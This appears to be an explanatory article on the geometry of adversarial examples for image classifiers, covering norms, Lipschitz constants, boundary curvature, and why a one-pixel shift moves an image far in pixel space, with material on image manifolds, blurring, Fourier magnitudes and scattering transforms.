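# Adversarial examples and the local geometry of input space: why small pixel shifts can produce large norm differences

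## What do "close" and "smooth" mean for an image?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture a label such as "cat" or "truck". The change to a picture can be too faint for a person to see. To study such changes, researchers treat each image as a point in a space with one dimension for every number that describes its pixels, and they measure a change as the distance between two points. This distance often doesn't match how different the images look. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can move it far in this space, even though nobody notices the shift.

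### An image as a list of numbers

A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes the usual format as an array with height, width and channel axes, where the channels are the three colours. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, therefore holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Listing these numbers in a fixed order flattens the array into the coordinates of a single point.

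Pixel space is the space of all such lists. It has D dimensions, where D is 150,528 in this example. Image files usually store whole numbers from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts every coordinate between 0 and 1. All possible pictures of this size then fill a cube, with the all-black picture at one corner and the all-white picture at the opposite corner. Nearly everything in between looks like television static. Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020) point out in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* that natural images make up a tiny fraction of the space.

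Once an image is flattened into a list, a pixel's neighbour is just another coordinate. If someone shuffled the coordinates of every photograph in the same way, the photographs would all turn into static, but the distances between them would not change.

### Measuring a change

Subtract one picture from another, coordinate by coordinate, and the result is a list of D differences. A norm boils that list down to one number, the size of the change. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the general definition, and two cases of it matter for images. For a change z with entries z₁ to z_D:

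- L2 norm: ‖z‖₂ = √(z₁² + z₂² + … + z_D²), the ordinary straight-line distance
- L∞ norm: ‖z‖∞ = the largest |zᵢ|, the biggest change to any single value

If every one of an image's 150,528 values changes by 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-step scale, the change has an L∞ norm of 8/255 ≈ 0.031 and an L2 norm of 8/255 × √150,528 ≈ 12.2. If only one value of the original image changes, from 0 to 1, both norms of the change are 1. The single-value change is therefore about thirty times as large as the first change in the L∞ norm, but only about one-twelfth as large in the L2 norm.

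The L2 size of a change is always between its L∞ size and √D times its L∞ size. Dividing an L2 distance by √D gives a typical change per value (the root mean square), which is easier to picture. For a 224 × 224 image, an L2 distance of 1 spread evenly over all the values changes each by about two thirds of one step on the 256-step scale.

L2 distances for images of different sizes can't be compared without this conversion. On a 32 × 32 colour image, D is only 3,072, and the same change of 8/255 to every value has an L2 norm of about 1.7.

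### The parts of a classifier

A classifier is a function on pixel space that computes a score for each class from an image's D coordinates. It predicts the class with the highest score. The margin over another class is the highest score minus that class's score.

The decision boundary between two classes is the set of points where their scores are equal and the margin is zero. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) write it as the set of x with fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x), where fᵢ and fⱼ are the two scores. In two dimensions, the boundary would be a line, and in pixel space it is generally a surface with D − 1 dimensions. Crossing it changes the predicted class where those two classes have the top scores.

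Each score also has a gradient with respect to the input, a list of D numbers that gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the score rises as that value rises. (Training uses a different gradient, taken with respect to the network's weights while the picture stays fixed.) The gradient points in the direction in pixel space in which the score climbs fastest, and its L2 length is the slope in that direction. The gradient of a margin therefore gives a good first guess at how to shrink the margin while changing the picture as little as possible.

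Most of the classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which compute their scores in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a convolutional network, many layers form their sums by convolution. Such a layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across its input. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds the products. The outputs form a new grid, called a feature map. The layer uses the same weights at every position. Each output depends on only a small patch of the input, so convolution uses the neighbourhoods that flattening discards.

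The stride is the distance the kernel moves between positions. Dumoulin and Visin explain that a stride of two is equivalent to moving the kernel one pixel at a time and keeping only every second output. A 3 × 3 kernel on a 5 × 5 image gives a 3 × 3 feature map at stride one and a 2 × 2 map at stride two.

The layers between the image and the scores produce numbers called the network's internal features. These features are a second representation of the image, and distances between images can be measured using them too. For instance, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* pairs test images with the training images whose last-hidden-layer features are nearest to theirs in L2 distance.

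### Lipschitz constants

How much can a function's output change when its input changes a little? The Lipschitz constant answers this with a single number. A function f has Lipschitz constant K if K is the smallest number for which

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K ‖u − v‖ for every pair of inputs u and v.

With K = 3, moving the input by 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.3. If a single score has a gradient everywhere on a convex domain, such as a cube, then K under the L2 norm equals the length of the longest gradient in that domain.

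The Lipschitz constant depends on the norms, which is why Luo and colleagues attach both the input norm and the output norm to it. For example, the average brightness of a picture is the mean of its 150,528 values. Raising every value by 0.01 raises the average by 0.01, so the constant is 1 under the L∞ norm. The same change has size 3.88 under the L2 norm, so the constant is 1/388, or about 0.0026. Saying that a classifier has "a small Lipschitz constant" therefore means little without specifying the norm.

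Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound for the whole network. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. This bound is often loose, because the direction that one layer stretches most may not be the one the next layer stretches most.

Dividing a margin by its Lipschitz constant gives a safe distance. If the predicted class scores 2 higher than a rival class, and this margin has a Lipschitz constant of 4 under the L2 norm, then no change with an L2 size below 2/4 = 0.5 can make the rival score higher. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes checks of this kind, with a separate constant for each rival class.

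### Three meanings of "smooth"

Rosca and colleagues call neural-network smoothness a "broad, vague, catch all term", and a lot of confusion about adversarial examples comes from mixing up its meanings. "Smooth" can mean continuous, so that the function has no jumps and the change in its output shrinks to zero as the change in its input does. It can also mean not steep, so that the function's Lipschitz constant is small, or not curved, so that its slope hardly varies from place to place.

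Functions of one variable are enough to show that these come apart:

| Function, for x from 0 to 1 | Continuous? | Lipschitz constant | Largest curvature (second derivative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step from 0 to 1 at x = ½ | No | None | Undefined at the step |
| √x | Yes | None: the slope grows without limit near 0 | No limit near 0 |
| 1000x | Yes | 1000 | 0 |
| sin(1000x)/1000 | Yes | 1 | 1000 |

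The third row matters most for what follows. A straight line can be arbitrarily steep. A line with a slope of 1,000 has no jumps, kinks or bends, yet a step of one thousandth moves its output from 0 to 1. This will surprise anyone who assumes that a "smooth" function has a small slope, when "smooth" may mean only that it lacks curvature.

Steepness and curvature both affect how far an image is from an error. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) illustrates this with several curves of the loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce, which is high when the classifier is wrong. The curves pass through the same point with the same slope and differ only in how they bend. The more sharply a curve bends upward, the shorter the step to an error. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) measures the curvature by applying the Lipschitz definition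 a second time, to the function's first derivative.

The decision boundary also has a curvature. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measure it using the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary while touching it at a given point. They define the curvature as one divided by the smallest such radius over the whole boundary. Balls of any size fit against a flat boundary, so its curvature is zero. A single number is a coarse summary because a surface with D − 1 dimensions can bend differently in each of them. Paiton and colleagues measured the bending direction by direction in networks that classify 32 × 32 pictures. At every boundary point they examined, the surface curved toward the image in some directions and away from it in others, like a saddle.

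None of the three meanings fits the label itself. Scores can vary continuously, but the label jumps from "cat" to "dog" at the boundary, and any classifier that gives more than one label must have a boundary somewhere. We can still ask for the label to stay constant near the images that matter. Rosca and colleagues write this as a condition on a ball around x, where x and x′ should get the same class if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε. The smoothness assumption is that this condition holds around training examples. Continuous scores don't guarantee it, because if the scores are steep, the boundary can lie very close to a training example.

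### Worst-case and random changes

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a glossary of the field from the US standards institute NIST, defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave. This definition doesn't limit the size of the modification, but researchers working with images usually add a limit, called a perturbation budget ε. They look for a change δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that makes the model give a wrong answer for the picture x + δ. The budget stands in for the requirement that a person should still recognise the original picture.

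The attacker chooses δ, which matters greatly in a space with so many dimensions. Let w be the direction that leads most directly to the boundary. Suppose we add noise to a picture by moving each value up or down by 8/255 at random, with equal probability. The noise has an L2 size of 12.2, as before, but its contributions along w mostly cancel, leaving a typical net movement of only about 0.031 in that direction. An attacker limited to the same L2 size can move the full 12.2 along w, about 388 times as far.

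Fawzi and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the boundary is flat enough, the random noise needed to change the answer is about √D times as large as the smallest change that would. Suppose the nearest boundary point is at an L2 distance of 0.5. Reaching the boundary in a random direction would then typically take a shift of about 190 units, half the distance from the all-black picture to the all-white one. So a classifier can withstand heavy random noise even when a tiny change in the right direction would produce a wrong answer, and a test with random noise will not reveal this weakness.

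In a middle case, the attacker might control only a random selection of directions and search for the worst change within those. With 1% of the dimensions, the required change is about ten times the minimum, which may still be too faint to notice.

### Where distance and appearance disagree

A change to an image can have a small norm and be invisible to people, yet still move the image across a classifier's decision boundary. The problem is then with the classifier, or at least with the position of its boundary. Possible explanations are the steepness of the classifier's scores, their curvature and the number of dimensions.

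The other disagreement does not depend on classifiers. A translation, or shift, moves the picture sideways or up and down without otherwise changing it. A viewer will not notice a one-pixel shift, but in a detailed photograph it can produce a distance greater than the 12.2 units calculated earlier, because each coordinate takes its neighbour's old value. Rosca and colleagues remark that the L2 norm is a notoriously poor measure of distance between natural images, and shifts are one reason.

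The ball of radius ε around a photograph may contain images that look identical to it but get a different label, which violates the smoothness assumption. The same photograph shifted by one pixel may lie outside the ball, where the assumption doesn't constrain its label.

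## Why does a one-pixel shift move an image so far in pixel space?

A one-pixel shift replaces each pixel's value with its neighbour's. Subtracting the old image from the new one therefore gives the differences between neighbouring pixels, and the L2 distance combines those differences over the whole image. Ghildyal and Liu (2022) point out that RMSE and PSNR, two standard error measures based on the L2 distance, are calculated as if the two images lined up pixel for pixel, so a one-pixel misalignment that people can't see changes both measures.

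### A formula for the distance

A shift can treat the edges of the frame in two ways. A cyclic shift moves the pixels that leave one side to the opposite side. A crop shift discards them and brings in new ones, as when a camera turns slightly. The cyclic shift is simpler to analyze because it only rearranges the pixel values.

Write x(p) for the value at address p, and xₜ for the picture after a cyclic shift by t, so that xₜ(p) = x(p − t). Multiplying out the squared differences gives three sums over all addresses:

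‖x − xₜ‖₂² = Σ x(p)² + Σ x(p − t)² − 2 Σ x(p) x(p − t)

The first two sums are equal, since they run over the same values in a different order. Call the sum in the last term R(t). It is the correlation of the picture with its shifted self, and at zero shift it is just the sum of the squared values. So

‖x − xₜ‖₂² = 2(R(0) − R(t)).

R has its maximum at zero, and the distance depends only on how far R has dropped from that maximum. For a crop shift, the strip of new pixels makes the first two sums differ slightly, so the formula is only approximate.

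### A ramp, a line and a disc

Three greyscale pictures show how much the distance an image moves under a one-pixel shift depends on what is in the picture. Each is 224 by 224 pixels, with one value per pixel from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Copying them into three colour channels would multiply every L2 distance below by √3.

In the first picture, the brightness climbs gently from left to right, by 0.004 per pixel, or about one step on the 256-step scale. A one-pixel crop shift, with the ramp continuing beyond the frame, changes every value by 0.004. The L2 distance is 0.004 × 224 ≈ 0.9, which is tiny. (A cyclic shift would put the brightest column beside the darkest, and that seam alone would raise the distance to about 13.)

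The second picture is a vertical white line on black, one pixel wide and 100 pixels long. Shifting it sideways by one pixel turns 100 pixels from white to black and another 100 from black to white, so the distance is √200 ≈ 14.1. Shifting it by fifty pixels gives the same distance, because the line no longer overlaps its old position after any sideways shift. In the formula, R(0) is 100 and R(t) is zero for all these shifts. Erasing the line would move the picture only √100 = 10, so by L2 distance a blank picture is closer to the original than a copy with the line one pixel over. The direction of the shift also matters, since sliding the line one pixel along its own length changes only the two end pixels, a distance of 1.4.

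The third picture is a white disc of radius r. As it moves sideways by a small amount t, it uncovers a thin crescent on one side and covers another on the other side. Each crescent is t wide, measured along the direction of motion, and 2r tall, so the two together have an area of about 4rt. Every pixel in them changes by 1. The distance is therefore about

√(4rt) = 2√(rt).

For a disc of radius r = 50, a one-pixel shift gives a distance of 14.1 and a four-pixel shift gives 28.3. The distance reaches its maximum, √(2πr²) ≈ 125, once the disc has moved 100 pixels and no longer overlaps its old position, so the first pixel of movement produces more than a tenth of the maximum distance.

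Shifting the disc four times as far only doubles the distance in pixel space, because each step switches a different set of about 200 pixels on or off. Changes to different pixels are at right angles, so the image's path turns at every step and the lengths of the steps combine by Pythagoras's theorem. Four steps of 14.1 therefore take the image √4 × 14.1 = 28.3 from where it started, not 56.6.

The L∞ norm counts only the largest change in any pixel. At a sharp edge, a one-pixel shift replaces a value from one side with a value from the other, so the L∞ distance is at least the full contrast of the edge. For the line and the disc, the distance is 1 whether the shift is one pixel or fifty, while for the ramp it is 0.004 after one pixel. In a photograph, an edge between a dark surface at 0.2 and a bright one at 0.8 gives a distance of at least 0.6, about nineteen times the earlier example of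 8/255. An L∞ limit of 8/255 therefore rules out a one-pixel shift of almost any photograph. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls this a "blind spot" of attacks that search within such a limit, because a model could withstand all of them and still fail on a one-pixel shift. The book also describes a measure of how unevenly a change moves the pixels, under which a pure shift has size zero.

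### An estimate for a photograph

Photographs are somewhere between the ramp and the line. Two statistics are enough for an estimate. One is the standard deviation σ of the pixel values, which measures the picture's contrast. The other is the correlation ρ between neighbouring pixels, which is 1 if neighbours always match and 0 if they are unrelated. Subtracting the picture's average from every value leaves all differences unchanged. After that, R(0) = Dσ² and, for a one-pixel shift, R(1) = ρDσ². Putting these into the shift formula gives

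distance = σ √(2D(1 − ρ)).

A value of 0.225 is adequate for the contrast. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, lists standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 for the red, green and blue channels of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. According to its documentation, these are roughly the average of each picture's own standard deviation, which is the quantity used in the estimate, though nobody knows any longer exactly which pictures were included.

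Neighbour correlations come from research on image compression, which exploits the similarity of neighbouring pixels. *Karhunen-Loève Transforms of Autoregressive Windows Based on Matched Symmetry Groups* (2026) uses a model with a correlation near 0.95 and cites measurements between about 0.9 and 0.98. Some collections fall lower: the test images in *Low-complexity 8-point DCT Approximation Based on Angle Similarity* (2018) averaged roughly 0.86. For a 224 × 224 colour image with σ = 0.225, these correlations give:

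| Neighbour correlation | L2 size of a one-pixel shift | As a share of the distance to an unrelated picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 46 | 37% |
| 0.90 | 39 | 32% |
| 0.95 | 28 | 22% |
| 0.98 | 17 | 14% |

Changing every value in the same image by 8/255 moves it only 12.2 in L2 distance. A one-pixel shift would move it less than that only if the correlation between adjacent pixels exceeded 0.99.

The last column partly explains why the distances are so large. An unrelated picture with the same average brightness and contrast has correlation ρ = 0 with the original and is 123 units away. A one-pixel shift moves the picture a fraction √(1 − ρ) of that distance, where ρ is now the correlation between the original and the shifted copy, whatever the picture's size or contrast. Because of the square root, a drop in correlation from 1 to 0.95 moves the picture 22% of the distance to an unrelated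 one.

These inputs come from different collections, so 28 is a rough figure for a typical photograph. Huang and Mumford (1999), in *Statistics of Natural Images and Models*, measured both statistics on the same pictures, using the logarithm of light intensity in about 4,000 photographs. The pixel values had a standard deviation of 0.79 around each picture's average, and the differences between horizontal neighbours had a standard deviation of 0.260. This implies a neighbour correlation of 1 − 0.260²/(2 × 0.79²) ≈ 0.946, which would change the estimate from 28 to 29. Ordinary image files don't store logarithms of intensity, so their correlation may be somewhat different, but it would have to be very different to alter the comparison with 12.2.

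A small shift can change a single picture by well over the estimate. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, shifted a photograph of Einstein slightly to the right and left and reported average squared changes per pixel of 871 and 873 on the 0–255 scale, with negligible loss of perceived quality. That is a typical change of about 30 steps per pixel, compared with about 18 for the estimate of 28 units.

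### Larger shifts, and the part that edges play

A natural guess is that if one pixel takes a photograph 28 units away, a hundred pixels must take it enormously far. They don't. Huang and Mumford also measured the average squared difference between pixels at many separations. This "difference function" plus twice the covariance is a constant, which is the shift formula again with averages over thousands of photographs in place of sums over one. At neighbouring pixels, its value is 0.260² ≈ 0.068. For separations from 4 to 200 pixels, it stays below about 0.8. Taking square roots, a shift of up to 200 pixels moves a photograph at most about 3.4 times as far as a shift of one pixel. (Vertical shifts cost more than horizontal ones at long range, probably because so many photographs have sky at the top and ground at the bottom.)

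So the distance rises steeply at first and then levels off, as it did for the disc. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) recounts an explanation by Ruderman, who studied the statistics of natural images in the 1990s. Pixels on the same object tend to have similar values, while pixels on different objects have nearly unrelated ones. The squared difference between two pixels therefore depends mainly on the chance that an object's border lies between them. A small shift changes most pixels little because they stay within the same object. Most of the distance comes from the minority near borders, which can change a lot.

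For a flat white shape on black, the link to borders is exact. In *Computation of the Perimeter of Measurable Sets via Their Covariogram*, Galerne (2011) studied the area that a shape shares with a shifted copy of itself. For small shifts, this overlap shrinks at a rate that depends on how much of the boundary faces the direction of movement, and averaging that rate over all directions gives the perimeter. A picture with more boundary therefore moves further. For example, 25 separate discs of radius 10 have the same white area as one disc of radius 50 but five times the perimeter. A one-pixel shift moves the picture of 25 discs a distance of 31.6 in pixel space, compared with 14.1 for the single disc. Hair, gravel and foliage have a lot of boundary, so pictures of them should move a long way.

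### The square-root law

Donoho and Grimes (2005), in *Image manifolds which are isometric to Euclidean space*, treat an image as a function on a continuous plane instead of a grid of pixels, so a shift can be as small as we like. An integral replaces the sum in the L2 distance. They were studying Isomap, an algorithm that tries to recover the hidden quantities, such as position, that vary across a set of unlabelled pictures of one object. All the shifted copies of one picture form a two-dimensional surface in the space of images, because two numbers (how far across and how far up) identify each copy. A low-dimensional set of this kind is called an image manifold.

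A smooth surface looks flat if you zoom in far enough at any point, and the plane it approaches is the tangent plane. Donoho and Grimes show that the surface of shifted copies has no tangent plane if the picture has sharp edges. For the same disc of radius 50, now without pixels, a shift of 1 gives a distance of 14.1. A shift of 0.01 gives 1.41, which is 141 per unit of shift, and a shift of 0.0001 gives 0.141, or 1,414 per unit. A tangent plane would require this rate to approach a fixed value as the shift shrinks, but it grows without limit.

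Wakin, Donoho and colleagues (2005), in *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds*, state the result for a range of moving shapes with sharp edges. For two positions θ and θ′ that are close together, the distance between the images is at least

c ‖θ − θ′‖^(1/2)

for some constant c > 0. The function from position to image is continuous, because the distance still shrinks to zero with the shift. But it has no Lipschitz constant. The function √x in the earlier table has this trouble only near x = 0. Here it happens at every position, so the surface has no tangent plane anywhere. Nor does it help to describe the positions with different coordinates, since the authors show that no choice of coordinates makes the surface differentiable.

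As a result, every path along the surface is infinitely long. The images of the disc at its starting position and 100 pixels away are 125 apart in a straight line. Measuring the path between them in a hundred steps of one pixel gives a length of 1,414, and using ten thousand steps of a hundredth of a pixel gives about 14,142. The total keeps growing as the steps shrink, just as a coastline's measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter.

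The straight line between the two images is not much use either, because it doesn't pass through shifted discs. Its midpoint is the average of the two images, which looks like a double exposure. For a disc and its copy four pixels over, the midpoint is 14.1 from either end and also 14.1 from the disc shifted by two pixels, which is the image we would want halfway. *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds* (2011) traces the failure of this kind of interpolation to the missing tangents.

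### Tangent planes that keep turning

Even if the surface has no true tangent, we can fit a plane to a small piece of it. Wakin and colleagues took all the shifts of a disc within some radius of a given position and fitted a plane to them using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a cloud of points spreads most. They then halved the radius and fitted another plane. On a smooth surface, the two planes would nearly coincide, and further halvings would bring successive planes closer together. For the disc, the two planes differed by about 30°.

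Each of the plane's directions is itself an image, made of the pixel changes that a small movement produces. For the disc, these changes form a ring around its edge. Halving the radius of the neighbourhood makes the ring thinner and its values larger, so the new ring only partly overlaps the old one and points in a different direction. As the radius approaches zero, the ring becomes infinitely thin and its values infinitely large. In this limit it has no finite L2 norm, so it isn't a direction in the space.

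Wakin and colleagues also worked out the angle exactly for a closely related method, which blurs the picture and takes the true tangent plane of the blurred version. The blur is Gaussian, meaning that it replaces each point with a weighted average of its surroundings, and its width is the standard deviation of the bell curve that supplies the weights. If the second blur is α times as wide as the first, then as both widths shrink towards zero,

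cos(angle) → √(2α / (α² + 1)).

With α = ½, this gives 26.6°, and a numerical test at two finite widths gave 26.4°. Each further halving turns the plane by about the same amount. With α = 1/100, the formula gives 82°, so the best plane for coarse movements is nearly perpendicular to the best plane for fine ones.

### Blurring makes the surface smooth

Blurring turns every sharp edge into a short ramp, so a small shift changes each pixel only slightly. For shifts much smaller than the width of the blur, the distance becomes proportional to the shift, and the surface formed by the shifted images again has tangent planes and finite path lengths. A blur with a width of 2 pixels cuts the one-pixel distance for the disc of radius 50 from 14.1 to about 4.7, and a width of 8 pixels cuts it to about 2.4. This agrees with the general rule in Donoho and Grimes that path lengths on the blurred surface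 are proportional to one over the square root of the blur's width, so quadrupling the width halves them. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) also blurs a moving square and obtains a path length proportional to how far the square has moved, with a constant of proportionality that grows as the blur shrinks.

Wakin and colleagues applied this idea to finding how far an object has moved between two pictures. The standard tool, Newton's method, uses slopes to jump towards the answer, but a surface with no tangent planes has no slopes to use. This explains why engineers had found, since the early 1980s, that it helped to start with heavily blurred pictures and sharpen them in stages. In one test on 256 × 256 pixel pictures, the first guess at a disc's position was wrong by 39 pixels in one direction and 49 in the other. Four steps, with the blur narrowing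 from 128 pixels to one, reduced both errors to less than a ten-thousandth of a pixel. With random noise twice as strong as the contrast between the disc and its background, the final errors were still below a third of a pixel.

When a moving square starts to leave the frame, as it would in a crop shift, the picture goes from having two moving edges to having one. This turns the tangent direction abruptly by 45°, however blurred the square is.

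### What pixels change

Real images have finitely many pixels, so the turning must stop at some scale. Wakin and colleagues note that it continues down to the finest scale the pixels can record. Below that scale, what happens depends on how a camera or program assigns a value to a pixel that an edge crosses. In *High-Resolution Navigation on Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds*, a companion paper by the same team, each pixel's value is the share of its area that the disc covers, which is roughly how a camera sensor records light.

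Suppose a straight vertical edge between white and black is 100 pixels tall and lines up with the grid. Moving it by a fraction s of a pixel changes 100 pixel values by s each, so the image moves a distance of 10s. At s = 0.01, the distance is 0.1, whereas the square-root law for a perfectly sharp edge would give 1. For shifts within a single pixel, the distance is proportional to the shift, so the infinite rates and lengths disappear.

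The distance still rises steeply at first, because a one-pixel shift moves an edge all the way across a pixel. The surface formed by the shifted copies is technically smooth, but it bends sharply over shifts of about a pixel, so a flat approximation is accurate only for smaller shifts. Wakin and colleagues found that this usable range grows in proportion to the blur. This matters for tangent distance, which compares images using such flat approximations.

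## How does the distance depend on the way an image is represented?

All the distances so far compare raw pixel values between 0 and 1. A program can describe the same pictures with other numbers, and this can change which pictures are close together.

### Changing the units and the axes

The simplest change of representation is a change of units. For PyTorch's ready-made classifiers, the preprocessing described in *Models and pre-trained weights* subtracts a fixed average from each colour channel and then divides by the channel's standard deviation of about 0.225. Subtracting the same values from every picture doesn't affect distances, but the division makes them about 4.4 times as large. A change of 8/255, or 0.031, becomes 0.14, and its L2 size over the whole picture goes from 12.2 to about 54.

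The division preserves the order of distances, apart from tiny differences between the channels, but mixing up the units can invalidate a test. If someone applies a budget of 8/255 after the division instead of before it, the attacker can change each pixel value by only 1.8 steps on the 0–255 scale, and the classifier will look much more robust than it is.

When a change of units makes distances larger, Lipschitz constants shrink by the same factor. The earlier example had a margin of 2 and a constant of 4, so its safe distance was 0.5. In the new units, the constant is 0.9 and the safe distance is 2.2, which covers the same pictures.

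A program can also change the axes, for example with the Fourier transform, which writes a list of numbers as a sum of waves, each with one complex coefficient. The coefficient's magnitude is the strength of the wave, and its phase determines where the crests fall. In the orthonormal version, each wave has an L2 length of 1 and is at right angles to all the others. Switching to these waves works like rotating the axes, so it preserves every L2 distance.

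The orthonormal Fourier transform does not preserve the L∞ norm. Suppose all 150,528 values of a picture are treated as one long signal, and each is brightened by 8/255. Only the coefficient of the constant wave changes, by 8/255 × √150,528 ≈ 12.2, so the L∞ size of the change grows from 0.031 to 12.2. If a single value instead goes from 0 to 1, the change spreads evenly over all the coefficients and alters each by 1/388, so its L∞ size shrinks from 1 to about 0.0026.

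An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows very different changes when it applies to Fourier coefficients instead of pixel values. Under the Fourier budget, an attacker could turn one pixel from black to white but could not brighten the whole picture by even a thirtieth of a brightness step.

### What a shift does to waves

Rotating the axes shows where the L2 distance between a picture and its shifted copy comes from, although it doesn't reduce that distance. Here we use the two-dimensional Fourier transform, applied to each colour channel separately. A cyclic shift moves every wave by the same number of pixels, which changes the waves' phases but not their strengths.

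If a wave repeats every p pixels in the direction of movement, a shift of t pixels changes it by

2 |sin(πt/p)|

times its own size. For a one-pixel shift, a broad wave that repeats every 100 pixels changes by 6% of its size. The finest wave, which repeats every 2 pixels, changes by 200%, because its light and dark stripes trade places. Fine detail thus contributes far more than its share to the distance. This suggests two remedies: weaken the fine waves, or ignore the phases.

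### Blurring

Blurring weakens fine waves more than coarse ones. A Gaussian blur with a width of one pixel leaves 95% of the amplitude of a wave that repeats every 20 pixels, but less than 1% for a wave that repeats every 2 pixels.

The same thing can be done by changing the distance instead of the picture. Ordinary L2 distance treats two neighbouring pixels as no more related than two at opposite corners. Sun, Feng and Wang, in *On the translation-invariance of image distance metric*, study an alternative called the image Euclidean distance. If z is the list of pixel differences between two pictures, then

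distance² = Σ gᵢⱼ zᵢ zⱼ, summed over all pairs of pixels i and j,

where the weight gᵢⱼ is a Gaussian function of how far apart the two pixels are. If one pixel loses some brightness and its neighbour gains the same amount, the product of the two differences is negative, and the two changes partly cancel. Sun and colleagues show that this distance equals a blur followed by the ordinary L2 distance.

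For the white line of the previous section, one pixel wide and 100 pixels long, a Gaussian with a width of one pixel gives:

| Change to the picture | L2 distance | Image Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Line moves 1 pixel sideways | 14.1 | 5.6 |
| Line moves 2 pixels | 14.1 | 8.3 |
| Line moves 50 pixels | 14.1 | 8.9 |
| Line disappears | 10.0 | 6.3 |

The distance now grows with the shift, at least for the first couple of pixels, and a copy with the line moved one pixel is closer to the original than a blank picture is.

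Blurring removes detail, so a pattern of one-pixel stripes and a plain grey square become almost the same point, even though they look different to us. It also doesn't always improve recognition. Sun and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour face recognition on three sets of small pictures, with two training pictures per person. The image Euclidean distance recognized 60.9%, 71.4% and 81.6% of the faces, and the ordinary distance was within half a percentage point each time. A filter whose frequency weights they fitted to labelled faces reached 73.9%, 75.3% and 84.1%. So the best frequencies to suppress seem to depend on the task, and they aren't always the highest ones.

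The paper's title could be confusing, because Sun and colleagues call a distance translation-invariant if it stays the same when *both* pictures shift together. Ordinary L2 distance already has this property for cyclic shifts, but the property does not determine how far a picture is from its own shifted copy.

### Fourier magnitudes

Keeping the magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients and throwing away the phases cancels cyclic shifts completely. The white line and all its shifted copies have identical magnitudes, so the distance between them is zero, while the blank picture is still 10 away. (A crop shift does change the magnitudes a little, since it brings in new pixels.)

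Fourier phases hold much of what we recognize in a picture. Shechtman, Eldar and colleagues (2014), in *Phase Retrieval with Application to Optical Imaging*, swapped the phases of two photographs and found that each result looked like the photograph that supplied its phases. *Numerical methods for phase retrieval* (2012) shows the same effect by combining a dog's magnitudes with a cat's phases, which produces a picture of the cat. A distance that compares only magnitudes would be zero between this picture and the original picture of the dog.

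The magnitudes contain exactly the same information as R(t), the correlation of a picture with its shifted self from the shift formula. Two signals with the same correlations therefore have the same magnitudes. Shechtman and colleagues give a small example that can be checked by hand:

(1, 0, −2, 0, −2) and (1 − √3, 0, 1, 0, 1 + √3)

For each list, multiplying every entry by itself and adding the products gives 9. Multiplying the entries by those of a copy shifted two places gives a sum of 2, a shift of four places gives −2, and any odd shift gives 0. The sums are the same for both lists at every shift, yet neither list is a shifted or reversed version of the other.

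Coincidences of this kind are rarer in two dimensions. If a picture has a black border that roughly doubles its width and height, the magnitudes almost always determine it, up to a shift or a half-turn. Without a border, many other choices of phases give a picture with the same magnitudes.

A second weakness of magnitudes is that a slight change of scale can alter them greatly, as *Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011) illustrates. Suppose we stretch a picture by 1%. A pattern with 2 waves across the frame now has 1.98, and its magnitudes hardly change. A pattern with 100 waves now has 99, so its strength moves to a different coefficient. Measured by magnitudes, the stretched 100-wave pattern is as far from the original as an unrelated pattern of equal strength would be. Yet in a picture 224 pixels wide, stretched from its centre, nothing has moved sideways by much more than one pixel.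 Mallat shows that, for small stretches, the change in magnitudes is proportional to the amount of stretching times the frequency. Because continuous images can have arbitrarily high frequencies, no single Lipschitz constant covers them all.

We could instead cancel shifts by aligning images before comparing them, for example by moving each image so that the brightest spot of its filtered copy is at the centre. This keeps all the detail. However, Bruna and Mallat (2012) prove in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* that the distance between aligned images is at least a fixed fraction of the distance between their Fourier magnitudes, so the same slight stretch can still produce a large distance.

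### The scattering transform

A stretch is one kind of warp, a change that moves different parts of a picture by different amounts. Bruna and Mallat measure a warp by how quickly the displacement varies from place to place. Call the largest such rate w. For a shift w is 0, since everything moves equally, and for a 1% stretch it is 0.01. They look for a representation Φ with

‖Φ(warped x) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C ‖x‖ w

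for some constant C. This is a Lipschitz bound in which the size of the warp has replaced the pixel distance. They don't ask for Φ to ignore warps entirely, because enough warping turns a handwritten 1 into a 7.

The scattering transform starts by convolving the picture with wavelets, short ripples that die away quickly, in several sizes and orientations. Finer wavelets respond to broader bands of frequencies, so a pattern that changes from 100 waves to 99 still activates the same wavelet.

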